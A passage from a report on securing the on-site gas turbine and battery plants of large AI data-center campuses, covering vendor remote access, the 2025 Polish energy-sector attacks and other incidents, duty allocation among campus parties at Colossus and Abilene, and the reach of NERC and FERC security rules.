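The campus might not need to disconnect from the grid. If its batteries and turbines cover the whole load, it can stop importing power while its breaker stays closed. This satisfies a request to reduce demand and avoids having to resynchronize with the grid later, but it leaves the campus exposed to grid disturbances. The owner should therefore check whether the utility is asking it to reduce demand or to physically disconnect.

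### Checking an order and refusing an unsafe one

The curtailment provisions of Senate Bill 6 don't specify how a customer should authenticate an order or whether it can refuse one on safety grounds. Both depend on the utility's procedures, the customer's contracts and any ERCOT program the site has joined.

Staff can first check whether the order came through the expected channel. Justia's *Texas Administrative Code* defines load-shed instructions as directives from the grid's reliability coordinator to a transmission company or its agent. So a direct call to the campus from someone claiming to represent ERCOT should prompt extra checks, unless the site is in a program that uses direct calls. Staff can call the utility on a number they already have and look for a matching public grid alert.

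Under NERC's communication standards, a person who receives a spoken operating instruction generally repeats it back. This catches misunderstandings but doesn't prove who is calling. Electronic orders can be faster and can use digital credentials, but someone who steals those credentials could send a convincing false order. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) lists a revision to remove the requirement that ERCOT give verbal instructions when deploying or recalling certain loads. Where phone calls are no longer standard, the owner may want to keep another way to confirm unusual orders.

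NERC's operating standards let utilities and generator operators decline an instruction if they can't physically carry it out or if doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. They must tell the grid operator that they can't comply. But PJM notes that computing loads are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards, so a campus can't assume the exception covers its computing staff. Its contract should specify who may refuse an order, on what grounds and whom they must notify.

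The site controller should also limit what an outside message can do. For example, it could accept a request to reduce grid imports but require local approval to open or close the main breaker. Staff should be especially careful with an order to reconnect. If the sync-check relay keeps the breaker from closing, they should leave it open until they understand why, even if the utility is pressing them to reconnect.

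## Vendor monitoring and other remote connections

Orders from the grid operator are only a small part of a campus power plant's outside traffic. The plant's connections to the turbine and battery makers often run day and night. These connections help the owner find faults early and fix them quickly, but they could also let a saboteur in through a maker's network.

An attacker could use a remote link that accepts settings or updates to stop a turbine, and perhaps every turbine of the same make at once. Nobody can do that through a link that only sends out readings, though the readings might reveal when the plant is short of spare capacity.

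### Listing every outside connection

An assessor should list every connection, including any that contractors installed or that staff switch on only a few times a year. Contracts and network diagrams will probably miss some. Cellular data bills, firewall records and a walk around the plant to look for modems and antennas can help find the rest. At a site with rented turbines, someone should repeat the search whenever a machine arrives or leaves.

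The table shows what to record for each connection. The entries are typical answers, based on engineering judgment, and a real site will differ.

| Connection | Data that leave | What can enter | Who should approve changes | What stops if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine maker | Temperatures, vibration, combustion readings, alarms | Advice, sometimes settings; updates to the monitoring computer | Plant manager | Outside fault detection and remote tuning |
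| Battery maker | Cell and inverter readings, charge, alarms | Settings, software updates, sometimes power commands | Plant manager, with a battery engineer | Remote diagnosis and updates |
| Rental or maintenance firm | Running hours, faults, fuel use | Repair settings, sometimes start and stop commands | Control room, for each job | Quick remote repairs |
| Grid operator or utility | Power flow, breaker positions | Requests to cut demand, sometimes breaker commands | Control room, under the connection agreement | The utility's view of the site; orders move to the phone |
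| Energy trader | Available power, battery charge | Schedules for charging, discharging or generating | Control room, within fixed limits | Trading income |
| Emissions reporting | Pollution readings, fuel use, running hours | Usually nothing; sometimes software updates | Environmental manager | Automatic reports, which staff can send later from stored records |

A grid-only campus also has some of these remote connections, including the utility's and often one to the maker of its standby generators, but most lead to equipment that is usually idle.

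The column on what can enter needs the most checking, because vendors use "monitoring" for very different arrangements. Some vendors only phone the staff with advice, while others change settings themselves. The owner should record software updates separately from settings, since an update can remove the limits that would otherwise restrict the effect of a bad setting.

Approval should mean that a named person at the campus can refuse a change before it happens. If the contract lets a vendor install updates whenever it likes, nobody at the campus approves them, even if someone there officially has that role.

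To fill in the last column, the owner can disconnect each link for a planned period and see what happens. This won't reveal effects that take months to appear, such as a software license expiring or a warranty lapsing.

### What the turbine makers' services can do

GE Vernova offers a monitoring service in which its engineers watch turbine data around the clock. They look for early signs of trouble in the combustion system, blades, bearings and valves, and compare each machine with others in the fleet. The site has to send data out for this service, but GE Vernova only has to send advice back.

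The company also advertises "Remote combustion tuning by OEM (original equipment manufacturer) experts". Tuning adjusts how the turbine burns its fuel, so someone has to enter new settings in the controller. It is unclear from GE Vernova's description whether its engineers do this through the link or tell plant staff what to enter. The owner needs to find out, because direct tuning requires remote access to the turbine controls, which the engineers wouldn't need if they gave staff instructions by phone.

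The turbine's separate trips should limit the harm from one bad tuning change. The larger concern is how many turbines one vendor account can reach. A rule that allows tuning on only one turbine at a time would limit the damage from a stolen account or a mistake.

On March 3, 2026, days after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, GE Vernova sent its monitoring customers a *Security Situation Statement* (2026) that referred to the conflict in the Middle East and possible cyber threats there. The company said its On-Site Monitors, the computers it places at power plants, were working normally in the region, and it reported no attack. The letter disclaims any warranty that it is complete or accurate, so it is useful evidence of how the company runs the service but does not prove that nobody had broken in.

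According to the letter, GE Vernova patches the monitors monthly, watches them with CrowdStrike security software, scans them for serious flaws and limits them to the network services they need. These precautions are sensible, but they involve putting software into the monitor, even if turbine data only come out. If the monitor can send messages to the turbine controls, the companies that update it have a possible route to those controls.

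Solar Turbines sells a similar service called InSight, and its *Digital Solutions* describes three tiers. Equipment Health Management assigns the customer a fleet manager at Solar, Technology Self Service provides tools for the customer's own engineers, and InSight Connect is a basic version that allows remote support from a field office. Other features stream detailed vibration data and estimate how long turbine parts will last. None of the descriptions mentions Solar staff starting, stopping or adjusting a turbine remotely.

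Two other products are worth asking the vendor about. Power Boost temporarily raises a turbine's output by letting it run hotter than its standard rating, but the description doesn't say who activates it or how. Solar Turbines has also marketed a cloud computing service to oil and gas sites that would "dynamically optimize power production" so the sites can run with less spare capacity. This service may only read data and display recommendations, or it may control the plant by setting the turbines' output.

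The Memphis and Abilene campuses have used turbines from both makers. But there seems to be no public record of which monitoring services, if any, either campus has bought or which functions it has turned on.

### Tesla's monitoring and control software

Tesla sells remote control as well as monitoring. According to Tesla's *Powerhub*, operators can send power commands from a control room on site or change operating settings from elsewhere, depending on the project. These settings include the schedule for charging and discharging and how the battery responds to changes in frequency.

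At an AI campus, a wrong frequency-response setting on the battery may be more serious than a bad schedule. It could leave the turbines to handle load swings alone, which could trip them. A bad schedule could leave the battery empty when the site needs it, but staff would have some time to notice.

Powerhub can also display generators, breakers, transformers and fire detection systems, including some equipment from other makers. A link that the owner thinks of as serving the battery may therefore carry information about most of the plant.

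Tesla also advertises over-the-air software updates and two products that can control equipment. Autobidder trades electricity and controls the battery to match, while Microgrid Controller coordinates generators, loads and islanding. A campus that ran both products with Powerhub would use one supplier's software in monitoring, trading and islanding. This would be convenient, but it would also create a risk of common-cause failure that extra batteries wouldn't remove.

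Tesla's *Megapack Maintenance Agreement*, a standard template, lasts 15 years and lets Tesla or its subcontractors do maintenance "remotely or in person", so people from firms the owner never hired could have access. The agreement also limits each side's liability in any year to that year's maintenance fee and excludes consequential losses, so the owner would bear almost all of the loss if a bad remote change stopped the computers. A company buying hundreds of Megapacks can probably negotiate better terms.

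Remote access may begin before the battery enters service. Under a commissioning procedure in a New York town's public files, Tesla first tries to commission Megapacks remotely. If that fails, it schedules a site visit 10 business days later for a grid-connected site, or 20 for a microgrid. An owner who wants no remote connection should agree on a different procedure before delivery.

A battery can also have more than one outside connection. According to a wiring diagram from the energy software company Energy Toolbase, Tesla's cellular network serves only Tesla equipment, so another company's controller needs its own connection. A cellular connection may bypass the campus firewall, in which case the firewall's records would not show it.

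All of this describes what Tesla offers, not what the Memphis campuses use. SpaceXAI has hundreds of Megapacks and may have its own arrangements with Tesla, since Musk runs both companies.

### The attacks on Polish power plants

On December 29, 2025, attackers struck wind farms, solar farms and two combined heat and power plants in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber response teams, covers at least 30 wind and solar sites and the larger of the two plants.

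At the wind and solar sites, the attackers disabled the controllers that connect each site to its local grid company. The grid companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. In two cases the attackers also disabled devices that handle both protection and control. CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the national grid.

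Every affected site had a remote-access service that was reachable from the internet and did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. CERT Polska also noted that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many sites. This is a particular concern for a rental or maintenance firm with machines at several campuses, because one stolen password could give an attacker access to all of them.

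The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Attackers tried to destroy data on its computers, but security software stopped the data-wiping program after it had started on more than 100 machines. Investigators found suspicious activity on the plant's network dating back to March, nine months before the attack, though they couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible for all of it.

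The attack on the smaller plant was closer to what an AI campus would fear. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at the plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and locked staff out of the industrial controllers. Staff restored the controllers from backups, the outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

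The attackers had entered through a private cellular network that the local grid company used to communicate with power sites. The network was configured to let its devices contact one another, so the attackers could reach the heat plant after breaking in at a wind farm. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route. It found that the same configuration is common in Poland and thinks it is widespread elsewhere.

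Staff at the plant first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way that day. They began recovery while the attackers were still connected, and resetting the controllers erased their logs. After an unexplained shutdown, an owner should therefore consider disconnecting outside links before restoring equipment, and should save the logs first if this doesn't delay urgent safety work.

CERT Polska advises plant owners to treat a private cellular network as untrusted. An owner who can't check how the network operator has configured it should trust it no more than the internet. The plant should allow only the connections it needs, keep administrative functions off the link, and watch for unusual traffic.

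CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them to a different group with moderate confidence. The defenses are much the same whichever group was responsible.

These cases are strong evidence that a remote connection can lead to a loss of generation, but weaker evidence of how long a gas turbine campus would be down. The steam turbine came back quickly partly because staff were on site and had good backups. A large islanded campus would also have to restart its turbines and computers in stages.

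### The Viasat outage and Enercon's turbines

Equipment can keep running when its vendor link fails. On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network cut off internet users across Europe. Enercon, a German wind turbine maker, used the network to reach its machines. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reported that the company lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 GW.

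According to Enercon's statement on the trade site evwind, the turbines kept generating electricity in automatic mode because each could regulate itself. By April 19, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had restored the link to over 95% of the turbines, according to evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a later account from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE, describes the turbines' remote monitoring and control as offline for several weeks. This means Enercon couldn't reach the turbines remotely, not that they stopped producing power.

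The case is only a partial guide to an AI site because wind turbines don't have to balance a campus's load. A gas turbine should also run without its maker's monitoring service, but a battery scheduled by an outside trader might not operate usefully if it loses contact with the trader. The owner can program a safe local schedule in advance as a fallback. This is useful even at a campus with no known enemies, because an attack on a telecommunications company can cut the links of a plant that nobody was targeting.

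### The disabled Deye inverters

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and showed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. Sol-Ark sells inverters in the United States that use Deye's technology, and early reports wrongly suggested that its products were affected too. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* later carried a correction.

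The cause is disputed. Heise online's *Photovoltaics* reports that Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely. Deye said the message came from an automatic check that the devices run regularly to see whether they are authorized for the country where they operate. It also said that only a few inverters were involved. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said that homeowners' inverters stopped working because they were disabled without authorization.

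If Deye's account is right, nobody had to send a shutdown command that day. This makes the case more relevant to an isolated campus, because cutting the link might not prevent a shutdown that the manufacturer built into the device. Before buying a battery or inverter, the owner should ask the supplier to state in writing whether the device checks a license, a location or an online account, and what it does if the check fails or can't reach the internet.

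### Undocumented devices in Chinese inverters

A May 2025 Reuters report, republished by TechCentral, relied on two unnamed people for its account of undocumented communication devices in Chinese inverters and batteries. Only one of them said that batteries contained such devices, including cellular radios. Neither person named the manufacturers or said how many devices there were. Reuters did not report that anyone had used the devices to cause an outage.

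The US Department of Energy has since examined about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Two of them communicated in ways that differed from their documentation, but the department judged the differences unintentional. The department shared its report with the industry but did not release it publicly, according to Groom, a Reuters reporter who saw it.

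This weakens the case for a widespread hidden threat but doesn't rule one out. Even if the 30 inverters were a random sample, finding no malicious device in them would be consistent with up to about 10% of all inverters having one. The reported results also cover only inverters, so they don't settle the claim about batteries.

The department's practical advice applies whichever side is right. It noted that documentation often lists only activated communication features, and that manufacturers may keep access for warranty or safety reasons. Owners should therefore inspect what is physically in the equipment and disable features they don't need.

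An ordinary software flaw can be as harmful as a secret device. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Jakkaru found in small inverters from the Chinese manufacturer AP Systems. The flaw could have let an attacker shut down tens of thousands of inverters at once over the internet, using only their normal, documented connection. AP Systems fixed it after Jakkaru reported it.

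In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put foreign-made inverters on its list of equipment that can't receive new authorizations, citing the risk that foreign firms could switch them off. In August the FCC limited the listing to inverters that operate in parallel with a utility and can accept a remote connection, wired or wireless. Some inverters that qualify as domestically produced are exempt. Models that already had authorization can still receive software updates that protect consumers, so the listing doesn't remove remote connections at existing sites.

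The regulator dropped inverters that can't connect to the grid from its list because the Department of War judged their risks to be mainly local. That makes sense for protecting the national grid, but a campus running on its own power could lose all of it in a local failure. For that campus, an inverter's absence from the list isn't evidence that the inverter's connection is safe.

The table separates the effects reported in each case.

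| Case | Lost visibility | Lost control | Lost output | Physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar sites, 2025 | Yes, for the grid companies | Yes, remotely | No | Disabled controllers; no reported damage to turbines or panels |
| Larger Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported; the attack targeted data |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Partial, as network devices went offline | Yes, briefly | Yes, briefly | One controller no longer started |
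| Viasat and Enercon, 2022 | Yes, for Enercon | Yes, remotely; local control continued | No | None reported to the turbines |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Owners still saw an error message | Yes, for the owners | Yes, at some homes | None reported |
| Undocumented inverter devices, 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Losing a remote view was more common in these cases than losing power, and none of them included reported damage to a generator.

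### Four ways to give a vendor access

An owner can choose a different kind of access for each vendor and each function. The table compares four options, again as engineering judgments.

| Type of access | Main security weakness | Fault detection | Repairs and updates | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous two-way | A stolen vendor account works at any hour | Immediate | Fastest | Easiest to satisfy |
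| Supervised and temporary | Harmful changes are possible during a session | Slower, unless data leave another way | Slight delay while staff open the link | Usually workable |
| One-way gateway | Nothing can enter through it, but other links may exist | Nearly immediate | Vendor gives advice and staff make changes | Needs an agreement on updates |
| No connection | Laptops and USB drives still carry software in | Depends on site staff | Slowest; may need a visit | Most likely to cause a dispute |

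Few vendors have to act within seconds, so few need continuous two-way access. A turbine's own controls and trips handle emergencies much faster than an engineer in another city could. The main benefits of continuous access are convenience and faster repairs at night or at a site with few staff.

With supervised temporary access, the link stays physically disconnected until staff approve a particular job. A named vendor engineer then logs in with a second proof of identity, and the system records the session and ends it after a fixed time. Someone at the site watches and can disconnect the engineer. This supervision works only if the person watching understands the change well enough to tell a normal tuning adjustment from a dangerous one.

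A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, lets the vendor keep its live view of the equipment. In a typical design, the plant side has only a transmitter and the vendor side only a receiver, so no software setting can reverse the flow. The gateway is best placed between the plant's controls and the vendor's monitoring computer. The vendor can then patch that computer freely without gaining a path to the turbines. The owner should confirm that the monitoring service works over a one-way link, since some software relies on replies from the equipment.

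Some functions need inbound messages that an outbound gateway can't carry, such as a grid operator's request to cut demand or a trader's schedule. The site can accept these through a separate link that carries only a few permitted messages, and the site controller can apply limits that nobody outside the site can change.

Disconnecting the equipment removes the network route for an attack, but the equipment still needs software, and a technician's laptop or USB drive can bring in malware, as happened at the American power plant in 2012. An isolated plant also needs its own specialists, spare parts and tools for spotting slow changes in vibration or cell temperature. Without them, the owner might miss a bearing fault, which is more likely than an attack.

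The value of faster repairs depends on how much spare capacity the site has. At the $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year that Gaffney cites, an extra day without a 16.5 MW turbine costs about $450,000 to $540,000 in lost computing if the site has no spare, and almost nothing if another turbine can take over. A full-day shutdown of a 1 GW campus would cost $27 million to $33 million, about as much as 60 extra days of repair on one turbine at a site with no spare. A campus with several spare turbines can therefore accept somewhat slower repairs in exchange for a lower chance of a site-wide shutdown.

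Warranties, though, can give the owner a reason to stay connected. The clearest published example is for Tesla's home battery, the Powerwall, not the Megapack. Tesla's *Powerwall Warranty* offers the full 10 years only if the battery has a reliable internet connection for software updates; otherwise, Tesla may limit the warranty to 4 years. According to Tesla's *Internet Connectivity*, an offline Powerwall keeps working in its last mode and still provides backup power.

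The Megapack may have quite different terms, because Tesla attaches a separate limited warranty to the purchase contract and a large customer may negotiate its own. A vendor has much less reason to be flexible once the batteries are installed, so before signing, the owner should settle whether the warranty requires a live connection, whether one-way data would satisfy it, and how the site will get urgent software fixes.

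For most large campuses, the best combination is probably a one-way gateway for monitoring and temporary, supervised access for repairs. The vendor can still spot most problems early, but remote repairs to a turbine or battery take somewhat longer. Continuous access is easier to justify for a small backup plant that can fail without stopping the computers, provided the connection can't reach any other systems.

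### What "air-gapped" means for a campus with its own plant

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. When a company calls an AI campus air-gapped, it may mean only the computers that hold its models. The batteries could still have a cellular link to their maker, and a false command sent over that link could cut power to the isolated computers.

A campus with continuous two-way vendor access is not air-gapped. A campus with supervised temporary access is more accurately described as "normally disconnected", because each session ends the separation. A one-way gateway gives strong protection against incoming commands, but data still leave the campus, so it would not count as air-gapped under a strict definition, and "one-way monitoring" would be a more informative label for an assessor.

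Even a campus with no vendor connections may have a link to the utility. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers got in through a controller that they reached over the grid company's private network. Investigators ruled out that the controller had been exposed to the internet. An owner who asks only whether the plant is on the internet could miss a similar route.

The power plant may also have an indirect outside connection through links inside the campus. This can happen if the plant exchanges data with the job scheduler and the scheduler's network connects to the outside. A gateway on the vendor link wouldn't block this route.

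A campus that runs permanently as an island can come closest to a real air gap because it has no grid operator or electricity market to exchange data with. A campus connected to the grid usually needs some way to send measurements and receive orders. Staff can take some orders by phone and enter them by hand, but this may be too slow for a service that requires a response within seconds. If it is, the owner has to choose between providing that service and keeping the air gap.

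## Who is responsible for the plant and which security rules apply

Campus staff can refuse a vendor's update only if a contract gives them that right. At a campus with its own power plant, the landowner, developer, turbine lessor, plant operator, cloud provider and AI company may all be different organizations. Each usually has contracts with only one or two of the others, so they can easily leave a security duty unassigned. Federal rules fill few of these gaps because they mostly protect the public grid.

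### Dividing the duties

Each duty should belong to one organization and, within it, to a role staffed at all hours. The plant operator should hold most duties because its staff can see and reach the equipment. The table gives judgments about who should hold each duty on a campus with all six parties.

| Duty | Who should hold it | What the others need | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Plant operator approves every account, including the lessor's | A current list of outside connections | Old passwords still work after a turbine changes hands |
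| Updates | Plant operator schedules them; lessor or maker supplies the software | Notice, so the cloud provider can plan large jobs around them | The lessor's service contract allows updates without the campus's consent |
| Alarms | Plant operator's control room | Alarms that could affect computing go to the cloud provider too | Some alarms reach only the vendor |
| Incident reporting | Plant operator tells the other parties; each party files its own legal reports | A shared deadline and contact list | A firm waits for proof of an attack before telling anyone |
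| Emergency shutdown | Anyone on site who sees danger to people; otherwise the control room | Automatic warning to the computers | Nobody has clear authority to restart |

The turbine lessor is often the hardest party to bring under the campus's security rules. It owns the turbines and may hold the service agreement with their manufacturer. If it does, the campus has no contract with the company that writes the control software. The lease should require the lessor to impose the campus's access and update rules on its suppliers.

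The parties should also agree in advance on who can authorize a restart. After suspected sabotage, the lessor may want to inspect its turbines while the cloud provider wants power back immediately.

Several companies may be legally required to report the same incident. Public companies in the United States must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of judging it material, which could apply to both a lessor and a cloud provider. An owner should also check whether CISA's rule under a 2022 law, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, is in force and covers the site.

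### Colossus

SpaceX's affiliate MZX Tech operates the Southaven plant, but another company has supplied many of the turbines. Cleanview names Solaris Energy Infrastructure as the main rental partner, with about 1,140 MW committed to the project, or 67% of Solaris's order book. The temporary fleet totals 1,776 MW, so some of the turbines probably came from elsewhere.

Ownership may have changed during 2026. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists a $2 billion purchase of mobile turbines due to close in May and an earlier agreement to buy another $925 million of turbines through 2029. Cleanview's summary of the filing doesn't name the seller of the mobile turbines. If SpaceX bought machines it had been renting, the lessor's remote access should have ended with the lease, and an assessor should ask for proof that it did.

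Tesla supplied $430 million of Megapacks in 2025, but it is not public what remote access Tesla kept. The utilities' role is better documented, since SpaceXAI is to build the equipment for its TVA connection, but there is no public information on who will operate the main breaker. Seven States Power Corp is building a 100 MW solar project at Colossus 1, which may bring in another company's inverters and vendor links.

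Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents computing at both campuses. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The terms reported by Cleanview don't show whether Anthropic can inspect the power plant, is told about incidents there, or gets money back after an outage. Companies often attach redacted copies of major contracts to filings like the S-1, so an assessor should look there first.

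Anthropic's agreement is with xAI, but xAI's affiliate MZX Tech runs the turbines, so Anthropic's rights over the plant depend on what xAI promised on MZX Tech's behalf. SpaceXAI also trains its own models in competition with Anthropic, so Anthropic should want a written agreement on whose computers lose power first if the plant has to shed load.

### Abilene

Abilene has a longer chain of companies. Lancium owns the land, and Crusoe is the developer. Cleanview lists Oracle as the leaseholder and operator of the cloud infrastructure, and OpenAI as the end customer.

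Crusoe applied for the plant's air permit. It also ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, ten in December 2024 and 19 in June 2025, but did not say where all of them would go. Crusoe is therefore the company to ask first about the plant's service contracts and remote access. But a developer can hire another firm to run its plant, and no public lease or power contract seems to name the operator of the control room or give OpenAI any security rights.

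Lancium plans to add batteries. If it owns them and Crusoe owns the turbines, islanding the campus would require the two companies' equipment to work together, and the companies would need to agree on who controls the site controller's settings.

At Colossus, one corporate group holds most of the responsibility, which makes duties easier to assign but harder for an outsider to check. At Abilene, each company has a commercial reason to check the one below it, but can do so only if its contract allows it.

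### What a tenant can demand

A tenant that doesn't run the plant shouldn't ask for a login to the turbine controls, since every extra account adds to the exposure. It can reasonably ask for:

- a list of the plant's outside connections, with the company responsible for each
- an independent security assessment, or the right to send its own assessor under a confidentiality agreement
- notice of a suspected intrusion within a fixed number of hours, even if the computers kept running
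- advance notice of changes that alter the risk, such as a new turbine fleet or grid connection
- an automatic warning before a planned loss of power, so that training jobs can save their work
- compensation for outages, and the right to leave after repeated failures

The third item matters because an intruder can wait before causing an outage. A tenant entitled to notice only of outages would have heard nothing during the months of suspicious activity at the larger Polish heat and power plant.

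The landlord can keep these promises only if its contracts with the lessor, the plant operator and the vendors contain matching promises. For example, OpenAI might need Oracle to get a right from Crusoe, which would have to get it from a turbine maker.

Large customers have a lot of bargaining power. Ninety days of Anthropic's fees come to about $3.7 billion, so SpaceX has a strong reason to keep Anthropic satisfied. But leaving is a slow way to resolve a security problem, and few other sites could take over that much computing within three months. A customer that rents a few machines will probably have to accept the provider's standard security report, and should check whether it covers the power plant.

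### When NERC's security standards apply

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the main US cybersecurity rules for power plants. They become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and they apply in Texas too, although FERC otherwise has little authority over ERCOT. The standards protect the bulk electric system (BES), the high-voltage grid and the larger plants that feed it. Whether they cover a campus plant depends on the plant's relation to the grid, regardless of how much the computers rely on the plant.

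A generator connected at 100 kilovolts or more normally belongs to the BES if it is rated above 20 MVA or is part of a plant rated above 75 MVA in total, according to NERC's *Bulk Electric System Definition Reference Document* (2014). The plants at Southaven and Abilene are both well above 75 MVA.

Exclusion E2 can remove such a plant from the Bulk Electric System (BES). It covers generators on the customer's side of the retail meter, and NERC's *Project 2010-17 Definition of Bulk Electric System (Phase 2)* limits it to those that provide no more than 75 MVA of net capacity to the BES. The site must also have standby power service from the grid or a registered generating company, or on terms that a regulator has approved. NERC (2011) explained while drafting the definition that E2 overrides the size thresholds for generators. A gigawatt plant that exports almost nothing can therefore fall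 outside the CIP standards.

It is less clear whether E2 exempts batteries. The BES definition has a separate entry for groups of small units that share a high-voltage connection and together exceed 75 MVA, and a battery with hundreds of inverters could fit that description. NERC's 2011 explanation says that E2 overrides the ordinary generator entry but doesn't mention the entry for groups. The owner of a large campus battery should ask NERC's regional office for a written decision.

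A permanently islanded plant has no connection to the BES, so the CIP standards don't apply to it.

NERC's *CIP-002-8* requires the owner or operator of a covered plant to rank its control systems by their possible effect on the grid. Under a long-standing threshold, control systems shared by a plant's generators rank as medium impact only if they could affect 1,500 MW or more. Most campus plants would therefore be low impact, the category with the fewest requirements, even if losing the plant would shut down a gigawatt of computing.

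In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* strengthened the low-impact rules by approving requirements to verify remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. The detection rule previously covered only vendor connections and will cover all traffic in and out. These changes address the kind of weak remote access that attackers used in Poland, but only at plants within the BES.

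### New rules for large computing loads

NERC has regulated companies that generate and deliver power, but not the data centers that use it. On April 1, 2026, it proposed registering computing loads of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). After receiving comments, NERC (2026) published a revised plan in August that raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts and included two kinds of registration, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator.

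The month before, FERC had ordered NERC to file its first standards and registration criteria by December 31, citing several grid disturbances that computing loads had caused or worsened (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). In October, the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The new duties will bind data centers only once FERC approves them.

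*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), an ERCOT presentation, describes the August drafts. Owners would have to give grid planners models of how their sites respond to disturbances, and update them at least every 13 months or after a major change. Data centers would have to follow the grid operator's instructions and keep a reliable way for staff to talk to the operator. Owners would also have to record when important circuit breakers operate, including those of on-site generators.

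Those recordings could help investigate sabotage, because a separate recorder can show which breaker opened first even if the controllers' logs are lost, as happened at the smaller Polish plant.

The August drafts contain no cybersecurity standard for the campus. According to Meier, a separate NERC group is to consider a security proposal. Rules on riding through disturbances are also due later, and NERC must give FERC a plan for the next round by March 1, 2027. NERC's existing guideline on large loads is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026).

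It is also unclear who would register at a campus like Abilene. The draft defines the owner as the entity that "owns and maintains" the site and the operator as the entity that operates it, but Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle split these roles. Ampyx Cyber's *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* (2026) advises companies to map who owns what before an incident occurs.

FERC has separately been changing how large loads connect to the grid. In December 2025 it found that PJM's rules for behind-the-meter generation didn't fully account for the loads such plants serve when planning future supply, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. In June 2026 it opened proceedings on the large-load rules of every regional grid operator it regulates. The operators replied on November 16, according to Howland (2026), *Grid operators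 file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Some of their proposals cover customers who bring their own generating capacity, which could lead to more on-site plants without adding any security requirements.

The June orders don't cover ERCOT, so they don't apply in Abilene. They also impose no requirements on utilities outside the regional grid organizations, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026), and TVA is one of those utilities.

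### Foreign equipment and European law

No general US rule stops a private campus from buying Chinese batteries. Congress's ban on six Chinese battery makers applies to military purchases from October 2027. Federal tax rules affect more projects. They make Chinese equipment more expensive, because a new battery can lose its tax credit if too much of its value comes from suppliers with ties to China. The FCC's listing of foreign-made inverters can also keep a buyer from getting a new model.

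Texas requires companies that register with ERCOT to report purchases of critical grid equipment from suppliers tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and to attest that those suppliers won't gain control of or access to critical systems. The owner of a campus plant in Texas should check whether the plant's registration triggers these requirements.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive generally applies to large commercial data centers in the EU. It requires operators to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to give authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. An American cloud company that sells services in the EU may also have duties under it. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of digital products sold in the EU, such as battery controllers. Since September 2026, these makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using,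 and most of their other duties start in December 2027. An American campus can't rely on the act directly, but it may benefit if it buys the same products.

### A hypothetical plant

Suppose a campus in Ohio has 24 gas turbines of 30 MVA each and a grid connection at 138 kilovolts. Its computers use 500 MW. The turbines total:

24 × 30 MVA = 720 MVA

Each turbine is above the 20 MVA threshold and the plant is above 75 MVA, so the turbines are part of the Bulk Electric System (BES) unless Exclusion E2 applies. It applies if the campus only imports power and has approved standby service from its utility.

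The owner then agrees to supply 150 MVA of spare capacity to the grid. This is twice the E2 limit, so the exclusion ends and the CIP standards apply, even though the turbines, their controls and their vendor links have not changed.

| Arrangement | CIP standards for the turbines | Proposed computing-load standards |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent island | No | No |
| Imports only | No, if it meets the E2 conditions | Yes |
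| Supplies 150 MVA to the grid | Yes, probably at low impact | Yes |
| Same, after expanding the plant to 1,600 MW | Yes, probably at medium impact for shared controls | Yes |

In the three grid-connected cases, the owner would still need a separate decision on any large battery.

If a lessor owns the turbines and another firm runs them, those two companies would register for the plant, and the owner and operator of the computers would register separately. All four could comply with their own standards without any of them taking responsibility for the link between the job scheduler and the site controller, so a contract would have to cover that link.

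### Should mandatory standards cover more plants?

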